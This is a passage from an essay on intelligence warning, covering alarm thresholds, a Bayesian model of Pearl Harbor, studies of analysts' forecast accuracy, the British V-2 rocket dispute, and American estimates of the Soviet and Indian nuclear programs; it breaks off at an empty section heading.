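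Doubling d′ to 3 would take much better evidence and would reduce the harm from errors to that of about 184 false alarms, but about five in six alarms would still be false. In the table, only the office that treats the two errors as equally bad has mostly true alarms, and it misses 97 percent of jumps.

The formula treats each month separately and assumes that a false alarm always costs the same. If people stop listening after the tenth false alarm, as the cry-wolf effect suggests, the cost of a false alarm includes the damage to later warnings, and the threshold for warning should be higher. The cost of a miss should include only the harm that a warning could have prevented, so a government with no useful response has little reason to accept false alarms.

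Organizations seldom calculate a threshold, and they may move it after a painful mistake. McClelland suggests that this happened in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He sees a similar sequence in the failure to anticipate the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the false alarm over Iraqi weapons that soon followed. Laboratory experiments show that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of errors change, but the link between these events is his conjecture. If he is right, both reactions replaced missed threats with false alarms without making anyone better at telling threats from non-threats.

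### Pearl Harbor as a calculation

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell applied this reasoning to the last ten days before Pearl Harbor. They imagined an analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division who updates the odds every 12 hours, then either issues an alert for a particular target or waits for more evidence.

The model has four parts. The first gives probabilities for the Japanese carriers' orders, covering six possible targets and whether the fleet would go there at once or take its time. The second divides the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles and estimates how the fleet would move between them. The third uses Bayes' rule to revise the fleet's likely position and orders as signals come in. It counts sources that depend on one another as one source. If a new report makes a source look less reliable, that source's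 earlier reports are also given less weight. The fourth compares the cost of an alert now with the expected cost of waiting, given how many days each response would take.

The analyst starts on November 26 with a Navy cable that placed the carriers near their home ports. After that, the only signal is radio silence. Blum and Paté-Cornell judged silence 80 percent likely if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean, and 50 percent likely if they were near one of the targets. They put it at 20 percent if the carriers were near China or Japan's island territories, where American analysts expected heavy radio traffic. Each silent half-day therefore made it slightly more likely that the fleet was in home waters or on the open ocean, and slightly less likely that it was approaching Manila.

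The model never assigned a high probability to an attack on Hawaii. After diplomacy broke down and a report indicated that Japan was forming two task forces, it gave Manila Bay an 85.5 percent chance of being the carriers' target and Oahu 9.5 percent. Even on December 6, it put the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5 percent. Yet it recommended an alert for Oahu on December 2, five days before the attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell had set the cost of a strike on Oahu without warning at 100,000 times the cost of an alert, so even a very small probability of attack was enough to justify an alert in the model.

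The alert is only as good as the model's weighing of a missed attack against a needless alert. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no historical evidence of how American leaders weighed the two, so they relied on what they call "the authors' sense of history." The model also needed about 14,000 judged probabilities and other values, although simple rules filled in most of them. Some of these values strongly affected the results. For example, starting with all six targets equally likely would have lowered the estimated chance of an attack on Manila Bay by December 11 from 71 percent to 16 percent.

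The model also cannot show how many false alarms the same settings would have produced. It assumes that Japan will eventually attack somewhere, so, as its inventors put it, "No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature." They ran it on a single crisis whose outcome they knew. An analyst willing to act on tiny probabilities might also have sent the fleet to sea in February and July 1941, when the carriers had gone silent before.

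Still, the calculation supports one criticism of the Navy's warning. Officials concentrated on the most likely target, when they should have multiplied each target's probability of attack by what the country stood to lose there. By that measure, Oahu deserved an alert even if Manila was nine times as likely to be attacked.

### Measuring real analysts

The value of such calculations depends on how well analysts judge probabilities, and few intelligence agencies check their forecasts against outcomes. One exception is a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked forecasts that its 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts had rated the probability of their forecasts on a scale from 0 to 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either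 of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

Of the 1,514 forecasts in the final sample, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. The average Brier score was 0.074. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best experts in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasting. The area under the ROC curve was 0.94, which means that in about 94 percent of pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, the analysts gave the higher probability to the one that happened.

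The analysts were also underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they estimated, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The tendency was stronger on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute the underconfidence to caution among people who must defend their judgments to skeptical managers and readers. They found that a simple formula for making the forecasts more extreme cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

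The sample left out forecasts that were too vague to score. About 16 percent of the unit's unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" without giving a numerical probability, and about 20 percent of those with numerical probabilities had ambiguous outcomes. When Mandel and Barnes added each group back separately, using middling values, the Brier score worsened only to 0.097 for the first group and 0.090 for the second.

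A later Canadian study by Mandel and Barnes (2017), *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the verbal probabilities in another 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found that the forecasts had good accuracy but were underconfident. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and warned that much of the accuracy disappears if readers decide for themselves what a word like "likely" means.

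A much larger study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found the opposite bias in 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they thought 90 percent likely to be true were true only 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than if they had answered 50 percent to everything. They also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever claim they were asked about. When Friedman asked half of a group about a claim and the other half about its opposite, the average probabilities added to 110 percent instead of 100. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274.

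The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Friedman's officials gave quick answers in a survey, mostly about current facts and often outside their specialty. The Canadian forecasts came from specialists who chose what to forecast, consulted colleagues and had managers review their work. An official who reacts to a warning in a meeting may be more like Friedman's officials than the Canadian specialists. American intelligence forecasts show no consistent pattern. Friedman cites one study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation that were overconfident at first and improved over time, and another of 99 forecasts that showed both biases.

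The Canadian scores are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about how well analysts can foresee surprises. The figures that Mandel and Barnes report imply that the forecast events happened either about 40 or about 60 percent of the time, far above 2 percent. If the bell curves have equal widths, an ROC area of 0.94 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2. If the imaginary office had that much skill, about 8 percent of its alarms would be true. Even that figure assumes analysts can recognize a rare jump as easily as the ordinary political events they follow every day.

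### What the arithmetic leaves out

Bayes' rule can only compare possibilities someone has thought of. If an analyst gives an event a probability of zero, or leaves it off the list, no evidence can raise that probability, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. An Army study of July 1941 listed five places Japan might try to occupy, and Hawaii was not among them. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu to their model because other reports warned that Japan might act "unpredictably," which in one case they took as a euphemism for attacking the American fleet. With the Army's list alone, the model could never have issued its alert. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their model can only warn of crises people have already imagined and cannot show that the starting probabilities are wrong.

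Deception causes a different problem, because an opponent who learns which indicators an agency watches can alter them. The random noise in a radar receiver, by contrast, does not change when the operator adjusts the threshold. If an army holds a large exercise every autumn, troop movements become almost as likely in a peaceful year as before an invasion, and their likelihood ratio falls toward 1. The opponent can therefore partly control how much the two bell curves overlap. Analysts who suspect a trick may start treating calm as a sign of danger, and they cannot use past frequencies to decide how far to take that reasoning. The d′ they measured last year may no longer apply if the opponent has since studied their methods.

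Even without deception, the likelihood ratio depends on what else could explain the evidence. In 2002 American analysts concluded that the aluminum tubes Iraq was importing were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. That was plausible, but as Friedman recounts, the tubes were for conventional rockets. An analyst who never considers rockets will not notice that evidence that fits a nuclear program well has a likelihood ratio near 1 if it fits a rocket program equally well.

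People with different theories can also draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Suppose two analysts in 1941 both start with a 10 percent chance that the Japanese carriers have sailed. The first thinks radio silence is twice as likely if they have sailed, so one silent day raises the probability to 18 percent. The second thinks silence is half as likely if they have sailed, because ships in port have less need of radio, so the same day lowers it to 5 percent. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and if neither reconsiders what silence means, their estimates will move further apart with each silent day.

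## The German V-2 rocket, 1939–1944

In 1943 British officials disagreed about a German long-range rocket, although they had the same agents' reports and aerial photographs. Some feared that rockets would soon kill tens of thousands of Londoners, while others thought the rocket was a hoax. Both views stemmed in large part from a wrong assumption about its fuel.

The German army's A-4, later called the V-2, was the first long-range ballistic missile. It was 46 feet long, weighed nearly 13 tons with its fuel, and could carry a warhead of just under a ton about 200 miles. In 1932, Walter Dornberger, an artillery officer, put a small team to work on liquid-fueled rockets, including the young engineer Wernher von Braun. The team planned the A-4 in 1936 and first flew it successfully in October 1942. German troops began firing it at London in September 1944.

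### From the Oslo Report to Peenemünde

Britain received its first good clue in early November 1939. An anonymous correspondent had offered the British naval attaché in Oslo a report on German weapons, and asked the British to accept by changing the opening words of a German-language news broadcast. They did, and he sent the report. It described two kinds of radar, remote-controlled glider bombs, large rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. The British did not know that the writer was Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German physicist. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, says the report covered so much that some officials thought the Germans must have briefed the writer to hoax them.

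R. V. Jones, a physicist who had joined the Air Ministry's intelligence branch that September, decided to trust the report. The British later confirmed both kinds of radar, and Jones used another detail to work out how a new German system would guide bombers to their targets. These successes were a reason to believe the rest of the report, including its claims about rockets. But almost nothing more about rockets reached London for three years, and the intelligence services had more urgent work.

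In late 1942 an agent whose reliability was still unknown reported rocket trials on the Baltic coast, and other informants soon linked such trials to Peenemünde. In March 1943 hidden microphones picked up one captured German general mentioning the rocket to another. Walker (1967), reviewing David Irving's *The Mare's Nest* for a CIA journal, dates serious British interest from that conversation.

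There was also plenty of noise. Hunt's *Lost In Space* describes an intelligence paper of April 1943 that mentioned a test launch in South America and warheads of five or ten tons. One prisoner, a tank expert who had been reliable about other weapons, told his interrogators about a 120-ton rocket with a warhead of 60 to 80 tons and a range of up to 1,800 kilometers.

The War Office thought the danger too serious to keep among intelligence officers, and that month it warned the chiefs of staff. They had Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, put in charge of an investigation. Jones had wanted to wait. In his 1947 lecture *Scientific Intelligence*, he complained that another intelligence section had caused endless trouble by "barking too soon." He thought intelligence officers should keep gathering facts until they could describe a danger well enough for people to take definite action. Sandys thought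 establishing whether the rocket existed and starting on countermeasures mattered more than learning its exact size.

In June, photographs of Peenemünde showed objects about 38 feet long and 7 feet wide that looked like rockets. On June 26, Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (1943), a report from Jones's section, concluded that the rocket was real and that the only obvious countermeasure was to bomb Peenemünde. Two days later Sandys, who had quarreled with Jones over when to sound the alarm, also recommended bombing it.

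### The dispute over fuel

British rocket engineers worked mainly with cordite, a solid propellant. Solid fuel burns inside the casing that holds it, so the whole casing has to withstand the pressure. An article on the website Weapons and Warfare estimates that a cordite rocket of the size in the photographs would have needed a steel casing about two inches thick and weighing about 20 tons, for a total of about 40 tons with fuel and a warhead.

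A liquid-fuel rocket carries tanks of fuel and an oxidizer, which supplies the oxygen for burning. Pumps force the two liquids into a combustion chamber, so the tanks can be light because they do not have to withstand the pressure of combustion. The V-2 carried about four tons of alcohol and five tons of liquid oxygen. Excluding the warhead, the rest of the rocket, including the tanks and engine, weighed only about three tons.

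The basic idea of a liquid-fueled rocket was already public. The American engineer Robert Goddard had launched one in 1926, using gasoline and liquid oxygen, and published a paper on the subject ten years later. A German prisoner who had probably watched an early test told the British that the fuel was alcohol, but they had no particular reason to believe him over other sources.

Because analysts had not identified the right fuel, their estimates grew alarming. In May 1943 Sandys suggested that the rocket might weigh 70 tons and carry a warhead of up to ten tons. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that one such rocket might kill 600 people, and that a rocket falling on London every hour for a month might in theory kill 108,000.

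Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, concluded the opposite, that the rocket did not exist. In Weapons and Warfare's reconstruction, he argued that only an enormous charge of solid fuel could lift such a rocket, and that a rocket that big would need a conspicuous gun or ramp to launch it, which nobody had found. Cherwell was right that a 60-ton rocket would have been a very odd way to bomb London. But he took this as evidence against the reports, when it was also evidence against the assumption that the rocket used solid fuel.

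At a Defence Committee meeting on June 29, Cherwell suggested that the rocket was a cover story for something else, possibly a flying bomb. The Germans had left the objects at Peenemünde in the open without camouflage, which he thought supported his theory.

More photographs could not have settled the matter, because a convincing dummy looks much like a rocket from the air. If Cherwell thought a hoax ten times as likely as a real rocket, no number of photographs would have changed those odds much. Because he already considered the rocket unlikely, a good signal looked to him like evidence of deception.

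Jones looked for evidence that a hoax could not easily explain. A rocket hoax would probably lead the British to bomb Peenemünde, so the Germans would attempt one only if the station did not matter to them. Jones had a circular about applying for gasoline coupons, written by a clerk in the German Air Ministry. It listed experimental stations, apparently in order of importance, and put Peenemünde above some that the British knew to be important. The clerk could hardly have expected the British to read it. Jones told the committee that the rocket was real, and the ministers decided to bomb Peenemünde.

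Walker blames Cherwell's resistance on jealousy of Sandys. His source is Irving's book, and an English judge found in 2000 that Irving had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence in other work. The engineering argument is enough to explain Cherwell's doubts. Cherwell still held them after the committee's decision, and in October he predicted that the rocket would turn out to be "a mare's nest," meaning an illusion.

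Jones had met expert disbelief before. In June 1940 he concluded that the Germans were guiding bombers with narrow radio beams, but a leading authority on radio said that such beams could not bend far enough around the earth to reach England. Officials nearly cancelled the flight that found the beams because of this objection. Jones decided that an expert is one more source of intelligence, who "spies on the laws of nature" and can be mistaken like any other spy. He thought that intelligence officers should check both the expert and the other evidence when they conflict, and that independent scientists trained in intelligence should make the final judgment.

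The rocket experts also added noise. In August, Sandys (1943) inferred from the rocket's supposed size and weight that its firing sites would probably need a railway. Other experts thought the rocket needed an initial push, most likely from a giant mortar, and intelligence officers spent months looking for mortars. Some informants had also mentioned large launchers, though they may have been describing other weapons. In fact, the Germans could move the V-2 by road and launch it from a small platform.

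Experts are still worth consulting. Knowing some physics helped analysts recognize that the tank expert's 80-ton warhead was nonsense. People also remember the experts who wrongly called the V-2 impossible better than they remember those who correctly dismissed weapons that never appeared.

### How the estimates came down

In the late summer of 1943, the British fuel expert Isaac Lubbock visited the United States and saw work on liquid fuels for rockets, including a pump that replaced heavy bottles of compressed air. Within days of returning, he sketched a liquid-fuel rocket of the size in the photographs. Ten of the eleven members of a British technical committee then agreed that such a rocket could carry one to five tons for 200 miles. The eleventh, Alwyn Crow, who ran Britain's own rocket development, rejected their figures but accepted that a multi-stage rocket built with the older technique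 might reach 130 miles.

Liquid fuel made the rocket believable, but estimates of its weight did not immediately fall. In November Sir Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, consulted the scientists and reported that a rocket of 60 to 70 tons was possible.

The correct weight came mostly from wreckage and captured documents. The Germans had moved test launches to Blizna, in occupied Poland, where the Polish resistance collected fragments of fallen rockets. One of the resistance leaders cycled about 200 miles with fragments and documents to meet an Allied aircraft, and reached Britain on July 28, 1944. Another rocket had crashed in Sweden on June 13. Two British officers who examined it found hints that the oxidizer was liquid oxygen, and engineers in England began to reconstruct the rocket. Documents and prisoners captured in Normandy revealed that the launching site was only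 a set of platforms in a road surface. According to *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history, the liquid-oxygen hypothesis resolved most of the remaining confusion.

| Date and source of estimate | Total weight (tons) | Warhead (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| April 1943, War Office paper | 9.5 | 1.25 |
| May 1943, Sandys | 70 | Up to 10 |
| June 26, 1943, Jones's section | 40–80 | Not given |
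| June 28, 1943, Sandys | 60–100 | 2–8 (explosive only) |
| Autumn 1943, ten of eleven experts | Not given | 1–5 at 200 miles |
| November 1943, Cripps | 60–70 | 10 |
| July 1944, Jones | Not given | 3–7 |
| August 10, 1944, Jones | About 12 | About 1 |
| Actual V-2 | Nearly 13 | Just under 1 |

The first estimate was close by luck, since it wrongly described a rocket 95 feet long that needed a launcher about 100 yards long. In his lecture, Jones contrasted his own figure of 12 tons with the rocket experts' 80 tons, but he reached that figure only in August 1944. In June 1943, his section's estimates had also ranged as high as 80 tons.

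### What the warning achieved

On the night of August 17, 1943, Bomber Command sent 597 aircraft to Peenemünde and lost 40. The raid killed 735 people, many of them foreign forced laborers. Hunt reports that Bomber Command thought it had delayed the rocket by four to six months, while Dornberger put the delay at four to six weeks. Both estimates are hard to check because the rocket also had serious faults. By mid-March 1944 the Germans had attempted 57 launches at Blizna, but only 26 rockets left the ground and four reached the target area.

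The raid on Peenemünde was worthwhile whatever the rocket weighed, and even if Cherwell was right about it, because the Germans were also testing their flying bomb, the V-1, there. The rocket's weight mattered much more for civil defense. By the autumn of 1943 the government had plans to move 100,000 people out of London, and in July 1944, with the size of the warhead still in dispute, the home secretary was urging the evacuation of a million.

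By late August 1944 Jones had described the rocket accurately to every department concerned, but the government was still surprised when the attacks began. Allied armies were overrunning northern France, where everyone had expected the launching sites to be, and on September 6 the vice-chiefs of staff decided that London need no longer expect rockets. An intelligence officer at the headquarters responsible for Britain's air defense objected that the Germans could still reach London from the western Netherlands. On the evening of September 7 Sandys announced that the Battle of London was over. The next day a rocket launched from near The Hague killed three people in the London suburb of Chiswick.

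Nobody could stop a V-2 in flight. It reached nearly 4,000 miles an hour and made no warning noise, according to *CROSSBOW*, a chapter of the US Army Air Forces' official history. Antiaircraft commanders proposed firing about 150 shells into the path of each rocket and gave this a 1 in 50 chance of success. Two scientists estimated the chance at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The chiefs of staff eventually refused a trial.

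Radar could sometimes detect a launch a few minutes before impact, but the government did not warn the public, because there would have been too many false alarms. From January 1945 the government did warn London's transport authority, which could close floodgates in the Underground tunnels beneath the Thames. Officials later classed only 8 of the 228 warnings as false, and only three rockets fell on London without one. But many of the real rockets missed the capital, so millions of people would often have taken cover for nothing. Closing some floodgates was far less disruptive, so a lower alarm threshold was reasonable.

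The rockets killed about 2,700 people in Britain before the launching units withdrew in March 1945. Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the air defenses, wrote in a dispatch published by The Gazette that the V-2 had been ineffective mainly because it was inaccurate and the Germans fired too few, not because of British countermeasures.

### Handel on technological surprise

In *Technological Surprise in War* (1987), Handel defined technological surprise as a one-sided advantage gained by using a new weapon, or an old one in a new way, against an enemy who does not know about it or has no countermeasure ready. By this definition, the V-2 was a technological surprise even after Jones had described it correctly. The advantage should last until the victim develops a countermeasure. In this case it lasted for the whole 200-day campaign, but it did not change the course of the war.

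Handel opened the article with a quotation about the gap between inventors, who do not know what soldiers want, and soldiers, who do not know what science could do for them. It took someone from an oil company to close a similar gap in Britain, between intelligence officers who had evidence of a rocket and engineers who knew only one way to build one.

He also studied deception, and *On Flexibility*, a book about how armies recover from surprise, reports that he distinguished hiding a capability from exaggerating one to deter an enemy. The rocket was real, but skeptics could dismiss a photograph of it as a possible hoax. The book also reports that Kam distinguished surprise by an unknown technology from surprise by a known one whose effects the victim misunderstands. Unusually, the British who believed in the V-2 overestimated it, thinking its warhead might weigh ten times as much as it did.

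Handel's examples also suggest that quick adaptation can limit the damage. In North Africa in 1941, the Germans turned 88-millimeter antiaircraft guns on British tanks. The British did not find out for several months, and a rigid regimental culture kept them from using their own antiaircraft guns the same way. *Desired organizational characteristics* (2021) uses both of Handel's examples to argue for flexible organizations that gather intelligence quickly after a surprise. The National Academies likewise recommend accepting that surprise is always possible and staying adaptable. Adaptability was less useful against the V-2, because no existing British gun was likely to hit one.

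Handel's advice to assume that the enemy knows as much as one's own side works when that side's laboratories have already made the discovery, as with the metal strips that confused radar. Jones, whom Walker quotes, was more interested in cases where the enemy succeeds at something that side's experts have failed at or never tried. In such cases he saw a prejudice that "as we have not done something, it is impossible or foolish." British experts in 1943 knew less than the Germans about liquid-fueled rockets, so assuming equal knowledge would have led them back to the idea that the rocket burned cordite, a solid fuel.

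## The Soviet bomb of 1949 and the Indian test of 1974

British experts misjudged the V-2 partly because nobody in Britain had built a large liquid-fueled rocket. The Americans who tried to predict the first Soviet atomic bomb expected it almost four years too late, even though their own country had already made one. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, after a secret program that the Americans had learned very little about. In May 1974 India also surprised American experts with a nuclear explosion, although it had done much of the preparation openly, with Canadian and American help.

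### Dating the Soviet bomb

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for predicting the Soviet bomb. Its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of whom had done intelligence work for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), they hoped to follow Soviet progress mainly through published research. But Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly during the war, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union.

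The analysts fell back on what they thought they could measure, such as uranium deposits and industrial capacity, and on how long the Americans had taken. In October 1946 they predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, but warned that this was "at best educated guesswork."

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* is a memorandum of July 6, 1948, from the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, to President Harry Truman. Hillenkoetter wrote that it was "remotely possible" that the Soviets would finish a bomb by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. He gave no number for "remotely possible," so Truman could not tell whether it meant 1 chance in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

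The analysts expected a long delay mainly because they believed a uranium shortage was holding the Soviets back. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium. Western governments also restricted exports of processing equipment. But a government that wants a bomb badly enough can make up for poor ore by processing more of it, though this takes more labor.

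The analysts based their early dates on the American timetable. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to go from that reactor to their first test, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. The Soviet test came about four months earlier.

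Steury thinks the American experience was a poor guide because it left out what the Soviets gained from published American reports, spies and captured German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb would work. The analysts believed that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets, but Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, estimates that it saved them a year or two. Even so, a forecast based on the American timetable alone would have been off by only months. Most of the error came from the extra years the analysts allowed for Soviet difficulties.

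| Date of estimate | Source | Earliest date | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | January 1950 | Not given |
| December 1947 | CIA | 1951 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| July 6, 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 23, 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | Not given | By January 1951 |
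| July 1949 | American interagency committee | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The British committee came closest to a real dissent. Its date was two and a half years earlier than the CIA's most probable one, though it too relied mainly on the scarcity of uranium. In Washington, the intelligence agencies of the State Department and the armed services agreed with the 1948 estimate, as did the Atomic Energy Commission. One intelligence director had objected to the December 1947 estimate. According to Northrup and Rock's account of the test's detection in a CIA journal, he thought such an optimistic finding would lull its readers into a false sense of security. He was objecting to the estimate's likely effect rather than presenting evidence for an earlier date.

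### The evidence that did not fit

The analysts did have one good signal. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory near Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the factory was making distilled calcium, which is pure enough to use in extracting uranium metal from ore. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Wartime aerial photographs of the factory supported the production figures. In mid-1947 a source there supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium going to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a team of German scientists was producing uranium.

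That much calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their June 1947 report, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium seemed to be for two large plutonium reactors. But they estimated that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium still in the ground, too little for reactors of that size, so they concluded that the program was going badly. Like Cherwell on the V-2, they used an assumption to reject evidence that should have made them question the assumption. Their reserve figures came from prewar geological surveys, but by 1946 the Soviets were mining other deposits in the Urals.

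The estimate of Soviet uranium reserves later rose, but the expected date of the first bomb did not change. Hillenkoetter told Truman in July 1948 that earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low. He therefore raised the estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could make by 1955, to a maximum of 20 if they finished the first in 1953 or 50 if they finished it in 1950. If scarce uranium was a reason to expect a late bomb, the higher estimate should have brought the expected date closer.

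By July 1949 the evidence was better but partly misleading. In a cover note to that month's estimate, R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, wrote that reliable intelligence had at last begun to support earlier educated guesses. The intelligence included proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. If the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Graphite can also slow neutrons, but Arneson had heard "not even low grade rumors" that the Soviets had any that was pure enough.

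Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet program, told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The heavy-water program was real, but it was noise for anyone trying to estimate when the first bomb would be ready. The lack of rumors about graphite meant little, since hardly any information about the bomb program was reaching the West.

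Arneson also mentioned a new chemical plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium, and the committee took it into account in choosing mid-1950 as the earliest date. But he discounted this sign that the Soviets were nearly ready, adding that they might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

On September 3, an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the test, and on September 23 Truman announced the explosion. Between those dates, the CIA repeated its old forecast. Burr cites a paper dated September 20 that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, although Steury dates the forecast's last appearance to August 24, five days before the test. Also on September 20, a panel of scientists told the Air Force that it thought the debris was consistent with an atomic bomb. Burr attributes the CIA's mistake to its analysts'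 isolation from scientific intelligence. As with Magic in 1941, secrecy may have kept the evidence from the people whose job was to interpret it.

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that he did not think the CIA had been surprised, because its estimate was wrong by only a few months. The test came about 10 months before the CIA's earliest date but 46 months before its most probable date, which the committee's chairman then read aloud. Giving two dates three years apart lets a forecaster claim to have been only a few months off after almost any outcome.

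In *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, Houghton (2013) blames a vicious circle in which analysts who thought the bomb was far off gave the government little reason to improve its intelligence, and poor intelligence kept their estimates wrong. Of the roughly 80 estimates the CIA's office wrote between 1946 and 1949, none dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. But more attention to the calcium would have revealed only that the program was large, which would have supported an earlier date without showing that the test would come in August 1949.

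### A bomb program with civilian reasons

India's program was much easier to observe. Roberta Wohlstetter studied it in *The Buddha Smiles* (1978), titled after a nickname for the Indian device, "Smiling Buddha." Zarate and Sokolski reprint a summary of this work, along with *Signals, Noise and Article IV* (1979), an essay she wrote with her husband Albert and their colleague Gregory Jones. The essay applies her distinction between signals and noise to dual-use nuclear technology, which has both civilian and military applications.

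Governments had known since the beginning of the atomic age that civilian and military nuclear technology overlapped. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, a postwar American plan for international control, described civilian and military development as largely "interchangeable and interdependent," according to the Arms Control Association. A reactor fueled with natural uranium turns some of it into plutonium. A separation plant can then extract the plutonium from the used fuel, and engineers can put it into another reactor or into a bomb.

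Canada gave India a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India agreed to use both only for peaceful purposes. India wanted the reactor for research, training, and experiments that would help it design its own power stations. It also built a plant called Phoenix, which had begun separating plutonium by 1965, years before India had a working power reactor. This plutonium was supposed to start up breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use.

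Training also had a civilian purpose. A country that wants nuclear electricity needs people who can run reactors, make fuel and handle radioactive materials safely, and those same people could help build a bomb.

India may have given these reasons sincerely, not to hide a weapons program. Wohlstetter thought that India decided to separate plutonium in 1956, long before it decided to make an explosive. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, which gave India a military reason to use what it had built. An agent who had read every Indian plan in 1956 might have found no intention to build a bomb, because no such intention existed yet.

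The civilian plan made little economic sense. Breeder reactors were decades away, so the plutonium would sit idle for years in a country short of capital. Nuclear power in general suited poor countries badly because it was expensive to build, efficient only on a large scale and difficult to maintain. The World Bank refused to finance it there, according to *Signals, Noise and Article IV*.

Waste of this kind was weak evidence of a military purpose, because an unprofitable separation plant was not much more likely in a country that wanted a bomb than in one that did not. Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States had made similar plans for breeders without much economic analysis, and many governments liked nuclear projects for their prestige. An idle stock of plutonium would have been a better signal if governments had paid only for civilian nuclear projects that were worth the money.

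The Americans themselves had promoted an even weaker civilian reason through their Plowshare program, which proposed using nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging. The program never produced a realistic economic use, but it allowed India to describe even a test explosion as peaceful.

### Rules that left nothing to report

Inspectors can warn of a violation only if the rules forbid something. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, countries with nuclear weapons promise not to help others get them, and countries without them promise not to acquire them. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of technology. India refused to ratify the treaty, but Wohlstetter and her coauthors thought its agreements with Canada and the United States were similarly ambiguous about what was peaceful.

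Justice Parker, a British judge who led a 1977 inquiry into a proposed plutonium separation plant at Windscale, thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged nuclear powers to give other members every assistance with civilian nuclear energy, including separating plutonium for them. Wohlstetter and her coauthors replied that Article IV applies only to activities consistent with the rest of the treaty, and that nobody can sensibly supply bomb material under a treaty against the spread of bombs. If a country may lawfully do everything except assemble the weapon, an inspector who finds plutonium ready for a bomb has found no violation.

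Parker was right that many governments had expected to receive plutonium when they joined. Wohlstetter and her coauthors attributed this expectation to the mistaken belief that plutonium from power reactors was useless for weapons. In 1976 American officials acknowledged that even a simple bomb made with this plutonium could reliably explode with the force of 1,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT.

Canada and the United States had said since 1966 that any nuclear explosive had a military use, but they never insisted that India publicly agree. After the 1974 test, India said that its device was peaceful and that it had broken no promise. Canada stopped almost all nuclear cooperation. The United States kept supplying uranium for the power reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and in 1976 the State Department argued that stopping would put the United States in breach of its own agreement. Wohlstetter and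 her coauthors searched Indian parliamentary debates and newspapers and found many people who accused the United States of a violation, but nobody who accused India.

### When warning time starts

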